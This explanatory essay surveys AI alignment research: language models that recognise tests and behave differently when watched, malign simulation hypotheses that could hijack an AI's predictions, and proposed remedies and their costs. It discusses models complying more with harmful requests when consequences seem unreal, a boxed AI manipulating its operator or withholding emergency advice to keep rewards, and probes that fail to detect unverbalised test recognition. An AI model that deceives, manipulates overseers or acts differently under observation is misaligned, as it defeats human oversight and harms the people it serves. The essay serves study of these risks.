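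The 2023 paper is now partly out of date. It described most training as learning to predict text, and most later fine-tuning as a way of bringing out abilities the model already had. It also warned that none of its safeguards would apply if fine-tuning turned the model into something other than a predictor. Developers have since trained their leading models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, so these models are harder to describe as predictors of human text. Researchers have also begun to measure evaluation awareness, which is whether the model itself can tell a test from real use.

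### Models that recognize tests

Many of the arguments depend on the assumption that a system can tell from its input whether its answer has real consequences and then answer differently. The experiments described here test that assumption, but a model noticing a test is different from a predicted human noticing that they are being predicted. None of the experiments involves a deliberator, and none has observed a malign hypothesis.

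Language models do seem to distinguish real conversations from tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights, using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told it was talking to a real user, and in the other, to an AI evaluator. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two, then used this difference to sort new prompts, half from real conversations and half from an honesty test. In every model, at least one layer gave a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though this may partly reflect the different writing styles of chat logs and test questions. The researchers had earlier versions of two of the models, and in both, the distinction was present before any fine-tuning, so even a network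 trained only to predict text can make it.

Another AI graded 3,000 answers from each model for signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of them. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would show any. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, the average awareness grade rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the internal difference can affect what a model says, but the experiment didn't measure whether it changed how safely the model behaved.

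A model's statements can also become less informative from one version to the next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But version 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for version 4.5.

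To study recognition that a model doesn't put into words, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to reveal it in code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The sign depended heavily on what the researchers told the model about its situation:

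| Source of the prompts | Sign appears when the model gets no hint | When told it is a test | When told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts built to study test recognition (EvalAwareBench) | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Without a hint, the model mostly responded to the format of exam questions and failed to detect many safety tests. In two sets of tasks that required tools, it showed the sign of recognizing a test at most 6.3% of the time, even when the researchers told it that the task was a test. The model therefore detects some obvious cues but has nothing like the deliberator's understanding of their situation.

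Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. They compared three families of methods, and the best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. If current tools can't reliably find a reaction to the format of an exam question inside the network, they are unlikely to find the belief about simulators that would indicate anthropic capture. But the study used only one model, and future tools may do better.

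The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed internal activity linked to test awareness and measured the effect on safety-related tasks. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, the size and direction of the shift in behaviour depended on the model. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits to the reasoning of eight open-weight models in 2026 and found small effects at most. A model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, however, and editing the written reasoning might leave that recognition untouched, so their result doesn't show that recognition has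 little effect in general.

Whether a model behaves better or worse when it is tested matters as much as how much its behavior changes. A model that behaves better in tests is like an employee who works harder when the manager is watching. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. The careless overseer from the payments example reasons in a similar way, although the paper explicitly avoids any comparison with human awareness.

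The task itself can also reveal that it is a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the surrounding scenario was. If the same holds for predicted people, making the room look more ordinary would do little to stop a deliberator from guessing what the question is for.

A high rate of correct predictions isn't enough to show that a model faithfully reproduces particular people. If 85% of accountants would approve a certain payment, a model that predicts approval for every accountant is right 85% of the time without using any information about the individual accountants. An outer AI that predicted the deliberator this way would miss any unusual argument, as the coarse model of the overseer would, including the insights the deliberation is meant to produce.

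Researchers could test this on the overseer's problem by telling one group of people that their decisions take effect immediately, and another group that an AI will nearly always act on a prediction of their decision instead. If 80% of the first group checked a payment carefully and only 55% of the second did, the researchers could see whether a model also predicted 55% for the second group. A model that predicted 80% for both groups would miss the effect of knowing about the prediction. If a model instead predicted 55% for the second group, nearly every decision the AI made would reflect the overseers' carelessness.

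## Which changes to the design reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Better prediction only partly reduces the risk, because an outer AI that perfectly predicted a scheming deliberator would carry out the scheme. Blind output and a policy of refusing threats both depend on the deliberator's resolve. Designers can also change the task they give the deliberator, how the AI weighs hypotheses, or how much an overseer knows about the AI's predictions.

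### People who live in the real world

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows, even when nobody can check) moved the deliberation out of the simulated room. Its outer AI judges a plan by predicting what people living under that plan would say they want. Those people don't have to settle ethics themselves, because they can delegate to slightly later people, who can delegate in turn, while the AI protects them all.

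Christiano moved away from the 2012 version mainly because an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version needs only easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. A lesser reason was that the 2012 deliberator is very unlike any real human and so might reach bad conclusions. He also wanted the predicted people to be indistinguishable from real ones, so that nobody could look around and conclude that they were responsible for choosing the AI's goal. A woman who goes to work and tells her AI what she wants next may have read about the design and wonder whether she is a prediction, but she sees no infinite computer or anything else that would confirm it.

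Someone asked Christiano how to get an opinion about our present decisions from a future person who is busy with their own life. Copying that person into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the original problem, because the copy would know they were simulated. Christiano answered that the AI should ask people only what they want their own future to be like. Answering that question is close to giving the AI their next instruction.

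Suppose the AI considers a plan under which a town asks it for a flood wall in 2060, and it can't build one because it acquired too few resources in 2030. The townspeople would say the AI had failed them, so it drops the plan and chooses one that gathers more resources. But under the new plan, those townspeople never exist. If they worked this out, they would have a reason to say they were satisfied. They might honestly rate their future at 0.4, while the people under the new plan might rate theirs at 0.6. If the townspeople falsely gave a rating of 0.7, the AI would keep the first plan and they would exist. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, though he thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of the problem.

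The redefinition therefore removes most of the evidence that would prompt a deliberator to scheme, but it doesn't remove the motive. It also removes the search for H, so outside simulators can't take control of it. Malign hypotheses are still a danger because the AI relies on predicted judgements, and the judgements tied to discarded plans will never actually be made. If the people choose to delegate to a simulated deliberator, the older problems also return.

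### Approving one action at a time

Designers could ask a person to judge only the AI's next action instead of defining a final goal. Controlling any one judgement would then give a simulator much less power. In the earlier example, an outside simulator spent 1 unit on copies to gain 20 by controlling the outer AI. If the same power were divided among 1,000 separate judgements, each would be worth 0.02, too little for a simulator to spend 1 unit on. But a simulator that could influence all 1,000 judgements with one set of copies would still gain 20. A short session also gives the person less time to work out what a simulator wants.

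*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) analyses a design of this sort. A human operator sits in a sealed room with an AI, asks it questions and rewards its answers. The AI maximises only its rewards in the current session, which ends when the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from power outside. Cohen offered prizes for objections, and Christiano won $20 for pointing out that the AI would give answers that look good to a human rather than ones that are good. Dai gave an example in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the AI has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the rewards would stop.

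Cohen suggested that a cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and come back better at recognizing good ones. That seems reasonable when a failed test does little harm, but people can't test a plan for the whole future and then ask for another. One commenter argued that the AI will manipulate the operator whenever this is easier than solving the problem, so it will never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly hard and proposed a second person who would watch the operator and could cancel the reward.

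Christiano also thought that anyone who relied on such a system would quickly fall behind competitors whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

### A different question in the same file

Like the 2012 design, Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, gives the AI an exact mathematical goal, but it bases that goal on a real event. A person receives a file, thinks for a while and saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The answer can be a formula that asks further questions in the same way, so many short sessions can add up to a long deliberation.

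The definition has to specify which file it refers to. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defines a search through possible universes for places where simple, fast programs can find the file and replace its contents. The AI also receives a large package of data, including a copy of Wikipedia and its own code, to help it identify its world.

A rival could try to capture this search by writing the same file somewhere else. Leake and Persson's main defence is to prefer matching states of the world closest in time to the search's starting point. If people write the file in 2030 and another civilization makes a billion copies a million years later, the search should ignore the copies. But this rule compares places within one universe, using one pair of programs for finding and replacing the file. It doesn't seem to exclude a simulator in a different universe, whose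 file would still be compared with ours on simplicity.

Answers must also carry a signature, a long string that people can compute but that the AI and the search programs can't. For example, computing it might require a quantum computer that the AI doesn't have. This stops a search program from making up an answer and reporting it as found. A simulator that could reproduce the whole session, including the quantum computer, would still produce a valid signature.

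The AI then combines the scores from all the locations where it might have found the file. The simplest method Leake and Persson mention is averaging, which lets a hijacked minority determine the action if its scores are extreme. Suppose honest locations have 60% of the weight and score two actions at 0.55 and 0.50, while hijacked locations have 40% and score them at 0 and 1. The weighted averages are 0.33 and 0.70, so the AI takes the action that the hijackers want. Leake and Persson suggest a bargaining rule that might make threats less effective, but their formalization leaves open what to do about hijacked simulations.

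QACI doesn't keep the person unaware of being simulated, either. Someone who knows the scheme, opens the file and finds a request for a good way to score actions can probably tell that this isn't the real session, because the real file contained something else. QACI also requires the AI to reason about possible universes and altered histories, which is the sort of abstraction Christiano abandoned the 2012 design to avoid.

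### Penalizing slow explanations

Unlike the universal prior, Cohen's original prior penalized slow programs. It gave a model of the world a weight of roughly

$$2^{-K}\beta^{\ell}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that writes out the model, $\ell$ is the number of steps the model can take in each session, and $\beta$ is a number below 1. Cohen mainly wanted to exclude models in which events outside the room affect the AI's reward, since they need extra computation. The same penalty should count against a hypothesis that has to compute a civilization.

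Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an objection about simulated aliens. An ordinary computer seems to need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics exactly, so the penalty on an honest simulation of our world would be heavy. A superintelligence in a simple, non-quantum world might predict our data with shortcuts and get a much smaller penalty. Suppose the penalty is one bit for every $10^{12}$ steps. If the honest simulation takes $10^{15}$ steps and the aliens' world takes $10^{14}$, their penalties are 1,000 bits and 100 bits. The difference favors the aliens by 900 bits, far more than the 80-bit lead in the earlier example.

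Cohen replied that designers could reduce the penalty, which would let the AI consider useful models sooner. But that would also reduce the penalty on slow civilizations. Christiano won $35 for a related objection, that simulated aliens could turn a simple model of the world into a fast approximation of it.

Another of Christiano's objections, worth $90, exposed a loophole in the prior, which penalized the model's running time but not that of the program that wrote the model. At $\beta = 0.999$, an honest simulation that takes $10^{15}$ steps loses about 1.4 trillion bits. A short program could avoid this penalty by computing every possible course of the next $N$ sessions in advance and storing the results in a table, so that the model would only have to look up each answer. The program needs a few extra bits to specify $N$, so the speed penalty has almost no effect until specifying $N$ takes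 about a trillion bits.

Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance that simulated agents would dominate his original prior at one in five, which he considered very high for this purpose. He changed the prior in 2019 and replaced it in the version he published in 2020. That version relies on an assumption about space requirements, which he and his co-authors tested empirically.

A speed penalty works especially badly for the 2012 design, because it would suppress any hypothesis that carried out the thousand-year deliberation and favor one that quickly guessed the result. The penalty makes more sense when the AI only has to predict an hour of an overseer's working day.

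### Asking the person when hypotheses disagree

A malign hypothesis can do no harm while it makes the same predictions as the honest one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) therefore proposes an AI that imitates a person and asks for help when its leading models of that person make different predictions.

The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the person to choose the rest of the time. Suppose an honest model gives a 5% chance that the person would approve a suspicious payment, and a malign model gives 99%. The lowest probabilities are 5% for approving and 1% for refusing, so the imitator asks 94% of the time. It approves the payment on its own only 5% of the time, however much weight the malign model has.

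This works only if the honest model is one of the leading models. A parameter $\alpha$ determines which models count. A model is included if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If malign models have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.001. For a lead of 80 bits, it has to be below about $10^{-24}$. Let $w$ be the weight of the true model before any data arrive. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model always stays among the leading ones with probability at least

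$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

They also proved that the imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then on average

$$\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the true model stays in the leading set with probability at least 99%. But the limit on the sum is about $4.8 \times 10^{15}$, which would allow the imitator to ask the person about that many times.

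Under another theorem, events the person would almost never cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts. The theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. With the same numbers, even for a single decision, the bound is informative only if the event would have had a probability below about one in $10^{73{,}000}$ with the person in charge. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

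The method did much better in a toy example, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Only three eighths of the steps needed a recommendation, so it asked for help in about 4% of those. However, none of the models was deceptive.

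Malign models could make the imitator ask for help much more often. In the discussion under Cohen's post about the method, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a commenter imagined a billion malign models that each lie on a different occasion, so that the person must answer a billion questions or some of the lies will succeed. Cohen replied that malign models have no reason to coordinate this way, since each would lie when doing so best served its own goals. The commenter answered that competent agents would still avoid lying on occasions when the imitator is certain to ask for help. Cohen also pointed out that a single consultation is enough to expose one malign model, even if it has a billion times the honest model's weight, so the number of separate malign models matters more than their total weight.

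Another commenter sketched a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose designers know that all malign hypotheses together have at most 10% of the weight. If the surviving hypotheses that predict yes have 70% and those that predict no have 20%, the malign ones can't have reversed the result, and the AI can safely answer yes. If the split is 50% to 45%, it asks. When the malign total is $\varepsilon$ and the true hypothesis has at least $\delta$, the number of questions grows roughly as

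$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

This is manageable if the two weights are similar. But one participant thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method useless. The same person asked whether it is safe for an AI to stop and wait, since many AIs might all stop at once.

No real person could carry out the 2012 deliberation, so consultation can't settle its result and is better suited to single actions. One advantage over counterfactual oversight is that the consulted person's choice takes effect immediately, which gives a causal reasoner who believes they are real a reason to check the payment. But if a person approves a cousin's invoices when consulted, their imitator will approve them too.

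Cohen and colleagues accept that a true model of the person will often be missing from the AI's list. They hope an imitator would still be reasonably safe if its best approximation of the person rarely caused disasters.

### A prior without simulators

Consultation would be less important if the predictor never gave significant weight to simulation hypotheses. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study the universes that simple laws can produce, the intelligent beings who might live in them, and what those beings would want and have the resources to do. Researchers could then work out which simulation hypotheses a predictor might consider likely and, in principle, design an "atheist prior" that excludes them.

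Kosoy thought this might be very difficult in practice. The research could also be dangerous, because anyone who learns what simulators want becomes easier to blackmail. She said people would have to commit beforehand to rejecting such blackmail.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested a more limited change. Malign hypotheses gain weight partly because the rule for reading the agents' signal is simpler than the rule for reading a camera. The commenter's prior would still choose the laws of a universe by simplicity, but would choose the rule for reading data from it at random from a large set of fast rules. A long description would then count less against a rule, so the agents' signal should lose its advantage.

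Someone objected that a program could run every possible computation and let the reading rule pick out the useful one. The reply was that a random rule is extremely unlikely to contain the particular instructions needed. That reply seems to weaken the proposal, because a complicated rule for reading a camera also needs particular instructions. The commenter thought it should be possible to prove a theorem about the idea, but didn't prove one.

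Even a correct reading rule would fix only one weakness. The choice of programming language and the anthropic update can also favour the agents, who will look for any mistake the designers missed. Excluding Dai's physical reconstructions of planets like ours would also require a way to tell them from the originals using only evidence available inside them.

### An overseer who knows what the agents know

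One participant in that discussion thought it was safer for the overseer to match the agents' knowledge than to anticipate all their tricks. If agents inside a hypothesis realize that certain decisions are especially important and copy only those, the overseer should realize this too and give the ordinary hypothesis the same advantage.

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define an overseer who could do this for any computation. Let $C$ be a computation and $A$ a system that answers questions about it. We find out what $A$ believes by asking. We can attribute beliefs to $C$ in any reasonable way, including by treating a part of it as an agent and working out what that agent must know. $A$ is better informed than $C$, from the designers' point of view, if

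$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the designers' expectation and $\mathbb{E}_A$ is $A$'s. In other words, if the designers hear that $A$ gives a claim 2% and $C$ gives it 99%, they should still expect 2% to be about right. A way of building such systems is "ascription universal" if it can produce a better-informed $A$ for every $C$. Christiano wanted $A$ to need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

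Suppose $C$ is a predictor that has found a program matching every digit of the brain recordings. The program contains a civilization and predicts with 99% confidence that the deliberator will tell the AI to build a certain machine. The agents in the program know that the machine would serve them and that the deliberator would never ask for it. They had to work this out to choose which false prediction to make, so it is reasonable to attribute this knowledge to $C$, even though $C$'s official prediction is the opposite.

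A universal overseer must therefore know it too. The overseer could start by looking for a way to describe the program's low-level steps in terms of people and plans. The essay discusses the same task for a program that simulates a room atom by atom, where an overseer has to work out that the room contains Alice and Bob and what they believe. Once the overseer recognizes the agents, it can see that they copied the recordings to gain influence, so their perfect record is no reason to trust them about a deliberation that nobody will observe. When asked whether the deliberator wants the machine, the overseer answers "almost certainly not" and explains why.

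Nobody knows whether HCH can do this. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano doubted that HCH would be universal if its participants could receive arbitrarily complex messages, which might make them behave badly. Restricting them to simple messages would protect them, but might also make some of their knowledge inaccessible. He was most worried about programs that predict well for reasons nobody can put into words, since an overseer would have no argument to check. He also thought a practical version would need further ideas even if the ideal version turned out to be universal.

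Universality also doesn't ensure that the overseer is honest, because the definition treats $A$'s answers as its beliefs and so assumes that $A$ isn't lying. For example, the library lover could know exactly what Sunday opening costs and still write $19,500.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predict people who live in the real world | Some scheming by the deliberator; capture of the search for H | Needs honest reports of the AI's predictions; people may hide failures so that they get to exist |
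| Approve one action at a time | Large gains from scheming or outside pressure | Answers only have to look good; users may fall behind competitors |
| QACI | Later copies of the file in the same universe | Very hard to reason about; hijacked simulations remain a threat |
| Penalize slow computation | Some malign hypotheses | May penalize the truth more than the agents |
| Ask when models disagree | Malign hypotheses, if a real person can answer | Possibly far too many questions; a good model of the person must be on the list |
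| Exclude simulation hypotheses | Malign hypotheses | Nobody knows how to write the prior |
| Ascription universality | Malign hypotheses, if the overseer is honest | No system is known to have it |
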